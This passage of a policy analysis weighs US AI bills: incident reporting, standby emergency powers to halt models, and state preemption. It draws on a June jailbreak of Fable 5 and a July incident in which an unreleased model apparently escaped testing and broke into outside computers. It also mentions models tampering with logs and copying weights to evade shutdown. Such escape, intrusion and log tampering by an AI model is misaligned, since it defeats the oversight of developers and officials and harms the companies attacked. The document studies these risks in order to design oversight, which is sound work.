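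| Invented case | Chance of an order | Project's value after an order | Expected gain from investing now | Expected gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague trigger, no time limit | 10% | $0.4 billion | $210 million | $245 million |
| Vague trigger, short time limit | 10% | $1.2 billion | $290 million | $264 million |
| Clear trigger that the company can take care to avoid | 2% | $0.4 billion | $282 million | $267 million |
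| Vague trigger, no time limit, and a rival takes customers during the wait | 10% | $0.4 billion | $210 million | $164 million |

In the first case the project is profitable, but the company does better by waiting. Either a time limit or a clear trigger makes going ahead the better choice, because a time limit reduces the damage an order can do and a clear trigger lets the company make an order less likely.

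Competition also gives the leading AI developers a reason to invest now, because they believe they could lose their position if they delay by a year. This is one reason to doubt that a standby power would slow them much. It would probably do more to deter investors who can easily put their money elsewhere.

A company also benefits from waiting only if it learns something in the meantime. If nobody issued an order or a rule during the year, it would learn little. It would learn most when Commerce or CISA wrote its regulations, and when an official first used the power against a competitor. Uncertainty should therefore be highest in the first year or two, and officials could reduce it by publishing examples of what would and would not justify an order.

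On this reasoning, the AI Kill Switch Act would create more uncertainty than the FRONTIER Act because its trigger is broad and its orders are open-ended. But the Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing a FRONTIER Act order, so a cautious investor would allow for it lasting longer than 45 or 90 days.

There is some evidence that uncertainty about policy reduces investment. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis (2016) built an index of policy uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that mentioned both policy and uncertainty. When the index rose, companies in industries that depend heavily on the government, such as defense and health care, invested less and hired fewer people. Cause and effect are hard to prove, because policy also becomes less predictable when the economy is in trouble. AI developers already face uncertainty without a new law, as the export controls in June showed.

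### What French firms did near 50 employees

The best-known recent study of regulation and innovation is *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen. It combines government records on French companies with data on their patents to see whether companies with just under 50 employees behave differently. Once a French company has 50 employees, it has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow stricter rules on layoffs.

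Larger companies are generally more likely to patent, but in the study the share that did so fell sharply just below 50 employees. Companies also normally patent more when demand grows in their export markets, because a new product can reach more customers, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They apparently saw little point in inventing something if the resulting growth would subject them to the regulations.

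The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. In the model, the regulations acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.7%. Most of the lost patents were for minor improvements. A company that expects a major invention to take it far past 50 employees has less reason to worry about the threshold.

The finding carries over only partly to AI developers. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for requiring a company to write a framework and undergo audits is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Even if the new duties cost a company near that threshold $5 million a year, that would be about 1.5% of its yearly AI spending. It would be odd for such a company to turn away customers to avoid that cost. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, much of which companies either publish or keep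 secret.

The compute threshold is more likely to change developers' behavior, because they choose the size of a training run in advance. A small company could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and avoid the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties and emergency orders. If better training methods compensated for the smaller run, the country might lose little innovation, but the government would know less about a capable model.

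American companies have gone to some trouble to stay below other regulatory thresholds. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) studied small public companies that could postpone the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on financial controls as long as outside investors' shares were worth less than $75 million. Some kept the value of those shares down by investing less, paying out more cash and releasing more bad news. An AI developer could similarly try to stay below a threshold by splitting in two or licensing a model through a partner. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls such behavior "avoision", because it falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, and argues that high compliance costs encourage it.

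The FRONTIER Act makes its top tier easier to avoid, because a developer needs a licensed verifier only if it exceeds both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, suggests that exceeding either one should be enough. A company could then avoid the duty only by limiting both its revenue and its research, which few would want to do. The drawback is that the duty could also reach a company with no revenue yet, although one that had spent $10 billion could afford a verifier.

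Rules that reach small companies can do much more damage. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store before and after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. A developer working alone has to pay for legal advice out of very little revenue. The federal AI bills mostly spare such developers, but an AI Incident Reporting Act designation could reach a small company that had modified someone else's model. Commerce should consider that cost when it sets the thresholds.

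### The case that even light duties are costly

The White House has favored voluntary arrangements. The law firm Akin Gump reads the June 2 order as putting American innovation and competitiveness ahead of broad regulatory requirements. It also reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise thought the Great American AI Act draft might do too little to protect innovation, even though the draft would have blocked some state laws for three years.

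Industry critics worry about which developers the rules would cover. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) warned that Commerce's compute threshold could burden open-source projects while missing some high-performing models. The concern about open projects is fair, because a university group that fine-tunes a public model has no compliance department and may not know how much total computation went into the model.

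Rinehart objects to duplication. He asks why a developer should have to meet a separate legal standard before release, and keep testing records for five years, if an independent audit has already found that its safety plan is working. His objection to the separate standard is reasonable, because two overlapping standards can mean paying for legal work twice. But the records are worth keeping, because in July it took weeks to reconstruct what the agents had done, and storing logs costs little compared with the computation that produced them.

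The critics could make a better argument about staff time than about money. An incident report needs someone who understands both the model and the network it ran on, and that person would otherwise be fixing the problem. A thousand hours of their time costs about $395,000 at the rate above but may be worth far more to the developer in the week after an escape. This is a reason to keep first reports short and allow supplements later, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does, but a weak reason to have no reports.

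Another criticism is that manual compliance will not keep up with AI systems, however much companies spend on it. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that developers will have to automate the work. Under a monitoring office, software could fill in most of each report from the developer's own logs, which would lower the cost per report. Someone would still have to check the report, especially if the model had tampered with the logs.

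### One federal rule or several state rules

Supporters of a federal law reply that it should be compared with the state duties developers already face. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". King warns that contradictory state requirements could force a company to sell different products in different states.

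So far the state laws mostly duplicate one another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists differences in reporting deadlines, maximum fines and registration, but a company can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one. New York's March amendments have since brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, which further weakens the argument that developers face a patchwork of differing state rules.

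A single federal rule could save developers a modest amount on paperwork. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each required as much work as Rinehart's estimate for later years under the RAISE Act, with no overlap. Complying with all three would take a developer 840 to 4,800 hours a year. Replacing them with one equally demanding federal rule would save 560 to 3,200 of those hours, or about $220,000 to $1.3 million a year at $395 an hour. The real savings would be smaller because much of the work does overlap. They would grow if many more states passed laws, or if states began to set different conditions for releasing a model, since a developer might then have to delay a release everywhere to satisfy one state.

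A federal law would save developers money only if it replaced existing duties. The AI Incident Reporting Act would leave state duties in place and add another report, though an inexpensive one. Congress could achieve much of the savings by letting developers use one form for every agency. The government says it is trying to do this for cyberattacks. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A shared form would also help with AI incidents, since a break-in by an AI agent could be reportable under both CIRCIA and an AI law.

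Improvised federal action can cost developers far more than duplicate paperwork. In June, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers. A standby power that required written reasons and time limits and allowed partial orders would probably have cost the company less. But developers would benefit only if officials used that power instead of existing ones, which the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would largely require and the Kill Switch Act would not.

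## Could the government act in time under each option?

In June 2026 the government took less than a day to restrict two of Anthropic's models, using export controls that Congress had not designed for AI emergencies. The episode is the best evidence of how quickly officials can act without a new law, and of the drawbacks of acting that quickly.

### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners working on cyber defense. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release of Fable several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The times below come from that article and from Anthropic's *Statement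 on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date and Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, night | Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells officials that it has found a way around the safeguards; at least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning |
| Friday, June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model |
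| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for all users |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license for any "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the models. The requirement covered every foreign country and every foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's noncitizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Export law normally covers foreign nationals in this way, because it treats sharing controlled technology with most foreign nationals in the United States as exporting it to their home country.

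Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses in other countries, but an address in Ohio doesn't show whether the user is American or Canadian. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The company said this affected hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

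Such checks would make the next order less disruptive, but they would not have addressed the danger officials feared, which depended on what a user asked the model to do. Anthropic eventually addressed that danger by training a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests.

The danger was probably smaller than officials thought. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, many found the flaws and every model it tested could write the code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later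 tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The administration disagreed. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which is a reason for delay even if Amazon's method was unremarkable. Another source blamed Anthropic for dismissing the report instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials decided to block access after Amazon's chief executive met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, and that President Trump approved the decision soon afterward.

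Officials acted quickly mainly because they did little assessment first. The assessment came during the following 18 days, while customers had no access to Fable 5. If the models had been earning $10 million a day (an invented figure), the interruption would have cost Anthropic $180 million. The government did not publish a test that the company had to pass. CyberScoop describes weeks of negotiation, and Lutnick said afterward that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

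Export controls are also badly suited to a loss of control, because they restrict who may receive a technology. In July they could have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from using its internal model, but its American staff could have continued the tests.

### One escape under four sets of rules

Suppose an unreleased model escapes a test environment and starts breaking into other companies' computers. Its weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can end the attack by shutting the model down. The table divides the response into six steps. Limits marked "bill" come from the U.S. House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act and the July House text of the FRONTIER Act. All other numbers are assumptions.

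| Step | No new law | Reporting office (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Standby power (FRONTIER Act) | Full regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer detects the escape | 9 days | 9 days | 9 days | 1 day |
| Developer reports it | 2 days | 7 days (bill) | 3 days (bill) | 1 day |
| Officials assess the danger | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| An official decides what to do | 2 days | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day |
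| Government delivers the order | Same day | Same day | Same day; binding on delivery (bill) | Same day |
| Developer complies | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| **Total** | **16 days** | **20 days** | **15 days** | **5 days** |

In July, OpenAI's first alert came nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, and OpenAI told the public two days after that. The first two columns allow two days for a decision because officials would have to find an existing law that fits or persuade the developer to act voluntarily. In June they did this in less than a day, but the model had already been released and an export statute fit the case. The last column assumes a rule that requires monitoring software on every test run, and government evaluators who already know the model.

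A reporting office is the slowest option in the table only because the table assumes the developer takes the full seven days the bill allows. A developer that would have volunteered the news in two days could still do so, which would bring the total to 15 days. If Commerce required reports of ongoing dangers within 24 hours, as the bill would allow, the total would be 14 days. The bill would make the biggest difference with a developer that would otherwise say nothing, because without the bill the government would have to wait for a victim to come forward.

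The AI Kill Switch Act would be slower under its formal deadlines. The U.S. House draft gives a company 15 days to report an incident, which would raise the standby total from 15 days to 27. Homeland Security could act sooner if it learned of the incident from someone else.

Neither standby bill sets a deadline for the official's decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could leave a report of an escape unanswered indefinitely. Congress could require a written decision within 48 hours of any report that a model is still out of control, even if the decision is to do nothing. The table's one-day figure would then be close to a legal requirement.

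Detection time matters more than any of these deadlines. Cutting it from nine days to one saves eight days, while cutting the FRONTIER Act's reporting limit from 72 hours to 24 saves two. Full regulation lets the government act sooner in this example largely because of its monitoring rule, which Congress could add to a standby power without adopting the rest of full regulation.

In most cases the developer would also stop the model as soon as it noticed the problem, as OpenAI began to do on July 19, before the government knew anything. The later steps matter when a developer misjudges the danger and carries on, or can't work out how to stop the model. They also matter to other companies, which need a warning so they can check their own systems.

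All four totals would be much longer if the model had copied its weights to a rented server, because the FBI would have to find the server and get a warrant. The FBI made innovative use of warrants to do something similar in 2021, after hackers installed back doors on thousands of Microsoft email servers. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on March 2. Six weeks later, on April 13, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a court order to remove back doors from hundreds of computers whose owners hadn't done so. Removing an escaped model might take longer because, unlike the back doors, it might keep moving.

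### Standby powers for the grid and the banks

Other federal laws have given officials emergency powers in advance. Three of them show what can happen between when Congress or a regulator creates such a power and when somebody needs it.

The closest parallel is section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015. The President must first declare in writing that a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm has created a grid security emergency or is about to. The Secretary of Energy can then order power companies to take emergency measures, without notice or a hearing, for 15 days at a time. Congress gave the Department of Energy 180 days to write the procedures, but the department took just over two years. No President is known to have declared such an emergency, so nobody knows how quickly the government could act under this section.

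The Energy Department has used an older power, section 202(c) of the same act, many times. On February 14, 2021, as a winter storm pushed the Texas grid toward collapse, the grid's operator asked for permission to let power plants exceed their pollution limits. The department granted it the same day. The operator knew what to ask for, and the department had issued similar orders before. U.S. Congress' *FAST Act* (2015), the law that created section 215A, had also removed an obstacle. Until then, a plant that obeyed an emergency order could be punished for breaking environmental law. The 2015 law also told the department to set up training for key emergency staff, and drills with the states and the oil and gas industry.

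Neither AI standby bill requires any training or drills. The bills also don't protect a developer that obeys an order from lawsuits by customers whose service stopped. Many contracts excuse a company that is following the law, but having a lawyer check a thousand contracts first will delay the developer's compliance. A one-sentence protection in each bill would avoid the problem.

Since 1932, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act has allowed the Fed to lend to businesses that are not banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed made a few small loans under this power in the 1930s and then none until March 2008, when it helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. On a Sunday that month, it announced a program to lend to the big securities dealers, and the program opened the next day. After the crisis, Congress required the Treasury Secretary to approve such programs. Even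 with this requirement, the Fed revived the lending to dealers in March 2020 within three days of announcing it.

The Fed did much worse with borrowers it didn't know. It announced in March 2020 that it would support lending to small and medium-sized businesses, but the Main Street program was not fully operating until July because the Fed had to write new loan terms and recruit banks to make the loans. It eventually bought about $17.5 billion of them out of a possible $600 billion. The securities dealers, by contrast, already traded with the Fed every day. Commerce could know frontier developers equally well because there are so few of them. CAISI's testing agreements are a start, but someone has to maintain those relationships when there is no emergency.

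The countercyclical capital buffer is different because officials have to turn it on before a crisis. US regulators created it in 2013 to make large banks build up extra capital in good times, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Banks could then use that capital to keep lending in bad times. The Fed decides whether to turn the buffer on and has never raised it above zero. It has argued that the financial system's weaknesses were not unusually severe and that banks already had plenty of capital under other rules.

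The Bank of England had raised its buffer to 1% by March 2020. It cut the buffer to zero on March 11, as the pandemic spread, and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending. The Fed had nothing to release because its buffer was still at zero. The Fed may have been right that other rules did the same job. Still, each year's decision not to raise the buffer looked reasonable by itself, because raising it would have imposed a visible cost to prevent a crisis that might never come. The Secretary of Commerce would face the same choice about a model that looked dangerous in tests but had caused no harm. An if-then commitment avoids that problem by making the precaution automatic.

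### Plans and exercises

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined whether the federal government could handle three kinds of AI emergency: a model escaping human control, a foreign government stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. It found gaps in the government's ability to detect and respond to such threats, and recommended making plans in advance. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise calls for developers and governments to agree beforehand on warning signs and on who must be told. Neither study can show how long a real response would take.

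In June 2024, CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, a four-hour discussion with more than 50 experts from agencies and companies. It ran a larger one that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. But the exercises dealt with human adversaries trying to break into AI systems, not with loss of control. Horizon's June 2026 guide still lists the CISA group that organized the exercises.

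RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises (2025) tested a scenario closer to loss of control. Players acted as the President's senior national security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents, and did not know at first who or what was behind the attacks. Their choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. In an emergency like July's, officials may spend much of the assessment time working out which developer to call.

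There appears to be no public record of a federal exercise built around a model escaping its developer, though the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents. The national security memorandum that accompanied the June 2026 executive order directs the Office of Personnel Management to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. The reserve would help if officials cleared the experts and gave them contracts before they were needed.

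The June episode shows that official plans can be a poor guide to which agencies will act. Neither the executive order nor the memorandum gave any AI security task to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. Yet Horizon reports that the bureau helped impose export controls ten days after the order. The White House cyber office that reportedly led the drafting of the order has only a few dozen staff and had recently lost some of its AI specialists.

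The events of June led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposal scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, officials might have learned within hours that Amazon's method was minor.

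A scale for escapes would need different questions: whether the model is still running, whether the developer can stop it, whether it has reached anyone else's computers, and whether its weights have moved. A duty officer could get provisional answers in one phone call if the developer had agreed to the questions in advance.

A good drill would take few resources. An official could phone each large developer without warning on a Sunday night, serve a practice order to suspend one function of one model for a group of test accounts, and time the response. The drill would test whether the phone numbers worked, whether the company could carry out a partial order, and whether anyone in the government knew who was allowed to sign. It would take up some engineers' time, but far less than companies would lose if officials first discovered these problems during a real escape.

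### A break-even test

A slower response can still be the better choice if it saves enough money. Let *S* be the yearly saving from the lighter option, *p* the chance of an escape in a given year, *d* the extra days of delay and *H* the harm per day. The lighter option is better if

*S* > *p* × *d* × *H*.

Suppose that lighter rules save $500 million a year but delay the response by ten days (the gap between the standby power and full regulation in the timeline), and that an escape does $1 billion of harm a day. The delay then costs $10 billion per escape. The two options break even when the chance of an escape is 5% a year, and full regulation is better if the chance is higher.

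These numbers are all invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

| Invented case | Break-even chance of an escape each year |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5% |
| Harm of $100 million a day | 50% |
| Extra delay of two days | 25% |
| Full regulation also halves the chance of an escape | 4% |
| Harm of $1 million on the first day, doubling every day | About 1.5% |

The fourth case matters because full regulation aims to prevent escapes as well as shorten them. Suppose the chance of an escape is *p* under the standby power and half that under full regulation. If an escape lasts 15 days under the standby power and five under full regulation, the expected difference is *p* × (15 − 2.5) × $1 billion, or $500 million when *p* is 4%.

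In the last case, the harm totals only $31 million after five days but almost $33 billion after 15. An attack that spreads from one company to its customers could grow this way for a while, which makes early detection much more valuable than it would seem from the average daily harm.

The same test works for a single rule. Suppose Congress added a monitoring duty to a standby power, and the duty cost each of five developers $50 million a year and cut the time to detect an escape from nine days to one. The duty would cost $250 million a year in total and prevent $8 billion of harm in an escape, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of an escape was above roughly 3% a year. The true break-even point would be lower, since careful developers would pay for monitoring anyway.

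Even if the result is well estimated, a law can pass the test and still be unfair to those who bear the risk, because developers would keep most of the savings while the harm would fall largely on other people. Making developers pay for the damage would narrow that gap, but only up to the amount they could afford. There is also no reliable estimate of *p*. The July incident shows that such events happen, but it caused far less than $1 billion of harm a day.

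The test fails altogether when the harm is irreversible. It assumes that the damage stops once the developer obeys the order, and that a large enough saving can make up for it. Neither assumption holds if a model permanently escapes human control. The harm then continues indefinitely, and the test's result depends almost entirely on whether someone estimates the probability of such an escape at one in a thousand or one in a billion.

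Even a faster order might not help once a model has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered three last resorts against such a model: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing another AI to hunt the first. All three had serious drawbacks, and he found that existing tools might not be enough. For this kind of harm, Congress should judge each option mainly by whether it keeps a model's weights from getting out. A reporting office does little to prevent an escape, and a standby power does little more unless an official uses it beforehand.

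## Would a minimal law lead to fuller regulation or block it?

If Congress passed a light law that proved too slow, the law would need strengthening. Critics of regulation fear that this would happen too easily, and that an office created to read incident reports would be approving models within a few years. Advocates of stronger rules fear that a weak law would reassure the public, use up the political will for a better one and stay in place for decades. The outcome probably depends more on whether the law also stops the states from acting than on how weak it is.

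### Could a small office grow into a regulator?

In September 2025, Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, told a House hearing that Congress must keep European-style regulation out of the country. Anyone who shares that aim has reason to distrust even an office without powers. Its staff would find gaps in the law and report on them. After an accident, Congress could expand an existing office faster than it could create one.

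Some supporters of the 2026 bills hope that a minimal law will lead to something fuller. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "only the first step" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Bullock argues this more fully in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He thinks the government may need to intervene seriously in AI within ten years, possibly within two, and that it can't build the necessary expertise in days or months. Even if the Commerce Department ran a new scheme badly at first, the law would be in place when officials began to take the danger seriously.

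Federal air pollution law grew in this way. A 1955 act let the government do little more than fund research and help the states, and by 1970 the government was setting national air-quality standards. But that took 15 years, and Congress had to vote for each new power. CAISI has existed since 2023 and has gained no regulatory powers. The SAFE AI Act, the heaviest of the five main texts of 2026, followed the July intrusion at Hugging Face, not a campaign by an ambitious agency.

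A small office would therefore make later regulation somewhat easier, but it could not regulate unless Congress gave it the authority. Critics can also ask for explicit limits in the law's text, like those in H.R. 9363.

### Could a weak law block a better one?

The states' experience so far is mildly reassuring. California's light law, S.B. 53, did not stop other states from going further. New York chose a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois added independent audits. Less than a year after S.B. 53 took effect, California officials recommended expanding it, although the state has not yet done so.

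Congress may be different, because it acts less often. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the parties now tend to resume cooperating after a crisis, as they did after the pandemic and the January 6 attack. If Congress responded to the July intrusion by creating a reporting office, it might do nothing more until the next disaster. But the June executive order and the September safety accord, both voluntary, do not seem to have satisfied the lawmakers who wanted binding rules.

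The 1965 cigarette labeling law is a clearer example of a weak law that blocked stronger ones. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission ordered tobacco companies to put health warnings on packs and in advertisements. Congress replaced the order the next year with a milder warning, on packs only, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law barred the commission and the states from requiring any warning in advertisements. The mild label did little harm compared with this ban, whose closest equivalent in the AI bills is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

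### How the preemption clause changed

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act is narrower. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people use one.

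Even this went well beyond catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause. Some conservatives objected too. Rep. Chip Roy (R-TX) called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

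Bullock thought the draft's federal duties were better than anything the states had, because Commerce could write detailed rules for them. He still judged the draft harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws. Its preemption clause used the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption law, so nobody could be sure how broadly courts would read it. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

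The July text of the FRONTIER Act came close to that trade. Section 9 bars states from imposing new duties on those three subjects where they concern catastrophic risk. It preserves general laws, protections for minors, rules for people who use AI, and states' control over their own purchases. The change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. King reports that Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

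The sponsors' summary names California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the clause's targets, but all three already exist and the clause bans only "new" obligations. If a court took "new" literally, the three laws would survive but the states could not improve them. California, for example, could not close the gap that the July intrusion exposed.

Timing is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the private market for checking developers would take years to build. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, states would lose the power to add duties that day, but developers would not have to follow a federal framework until March 2028. If Commerce licensed the first verifier in early 2028, the largest developers might not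 have to hire one until early 2029. The group also objects that the preemption clause has no expiry date and that courts might apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers.

Trahan's November revision would instead keep stronger state laws, making the federal rule a minimum. The Center for American Progress (2025) recommends this approach, citing the Clean Air Act. That act lets states set stricter limits for factories, but for new cars, only California may write its own standards, which other states may copy. An AI model is more like a car than a factory, since a company sells the same one everywhere. Congress could treat AI models the way the act treats cars, so that developers would face at most two sets of rules.

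The revision greatly reduces the risk that a weak federal law will block fuller regulation. It also removes much of what attracted Republicans and industry. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed, according to Bullock.

### If courts strike down only the federal duties

Preemption could also remain in force after a court strikes down the federal rules meant to replace state law. Courts that find part of a federal statute unconstitutional usually try to save the rest. If a judge struck down the FRONTIER Act's audit duty but left section 9 in place, there would be no federal audit requirement, and states could not create new ones.

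Developers would have grounds to sue. The FRONTIER Act requires them to publish safety frameworks and reports, and LawAI explains that laws compelling companies to publish information can face First Amendment scrutiny. In a challenge to a California law on websites that children use, a district court found that several provisions probably violated the First Amendment and could not be separated from the rest of the law, according to the appeals court opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (FindLaw). The district court was willing to block the whole law, but Congress shouldn't count on the same result for a federal law.

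A free-speech ruling would probably doom similar state laws, because the First Amendment also binds the states. Preemption would do more harm if the defect affected only the federal law. A court might hold, for instance, that Congress had given private verifiers too much government power, or that Commerce's rules went beyond what the bill allowed. A state could then lawfully regulate in its place if section 9 did not forbid it.

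The sponsors' summary lists no clause dealing with this. A one-sentence clause would be enough if it barred state duties on a subject only while developers must comply with the federal duty on that subject. If the federal audit rules no longer applied, states could require audits again, but the federal reporting duty and the emergency power would continue. An all-or-nothing clause would be worse, because a successful challenge to one duty would also end the emergency power.

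The same sentence would delay preemption until the federal duties took effect, so state laws would still apply if the agency never wrote its rules. It would also give developers a reason not to sue, since winning would expose them to state laws again. Developers could reasonably ask for 90 days' notice before state duties returned, so that a temporary ruling did not force them to change their systems twice.

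### Where the main actors stand

The White House opposes state AI laws but has resisted binding federal rules. In September, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, Solender reports. An earlier executive order directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws by March 11, 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, by late June only the Justice Department had met the deadline, by setting up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

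An executive order can't displace state law by itself, so the White House needs Congress to preempt it. Supporters of federal duties can therefore ask for those duties in return for supporting preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed rules for emerging technology and found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement. Over the summer the administration discussed backing child-safety bills in return for preemption limited to the subjects those bills covered, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. A package that left out frontier safety would not preempt S.B. 53. But the legal journal Just Security lists reporting laws for frontier developers as the White House's first target, so the administration may want preemption to cover them.

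The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that one national standard can protect the public without slowing American companies. Rep. Scott Peters (D-CA) also said time was running out to get AI policy right. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the July bill largely because it expects the details to change. King argues that Congress could later replace the parts tied to today's models without rebuilding the system of verifiers. On this view, a law that is easy to amend is better than a stronger one that might be outdated before it passed.

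Americans for Responsible Innovation would let federal law override state law on loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but only if the government sets mandatory safety standards with independent checks. Its president, former Rep. Brad Carson, objects that the July bill lets developers decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justify releasing it. A bill that only created a reporting office would not meet the group's conditions, so the group would presumably insist that it leave state law alone, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does.

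The Alliance for Secure AI responded similarly to the June draft. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A monitoring office would fall far short of that, but it would not prevent a later pause and might supply evidence for one. The July FRONTIER Act could complicate a pause, because its exclusivity clause would require drafters to override section 8 explicitly.

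### Expiry dates, reviews and required votes

An expiry date forces Congress to return to a subject, but it favors whoever is content to let the law lapse. The 1965 ban on requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements expired in mid-1969. As that date approached, regulators proposed new restrictions, and Congress soon banned cigarette commercials from radio and television. The same law barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, and that provision had no expiry date.

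Temporary preemption can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

Under the June draft, preemption and CAISI's authorities would have expired together, so the states could have regained their powers just as the main federal office lost its own. Letting preemption expire but keeping the office would be better. Developers that wanted a single national rule would then have to ask Congress to renew preemption, and lawmakers could demand improvements in return. Critics of regulation might fairly ask for an expiry date on the emergency power too, since it is the part most open to abuse.

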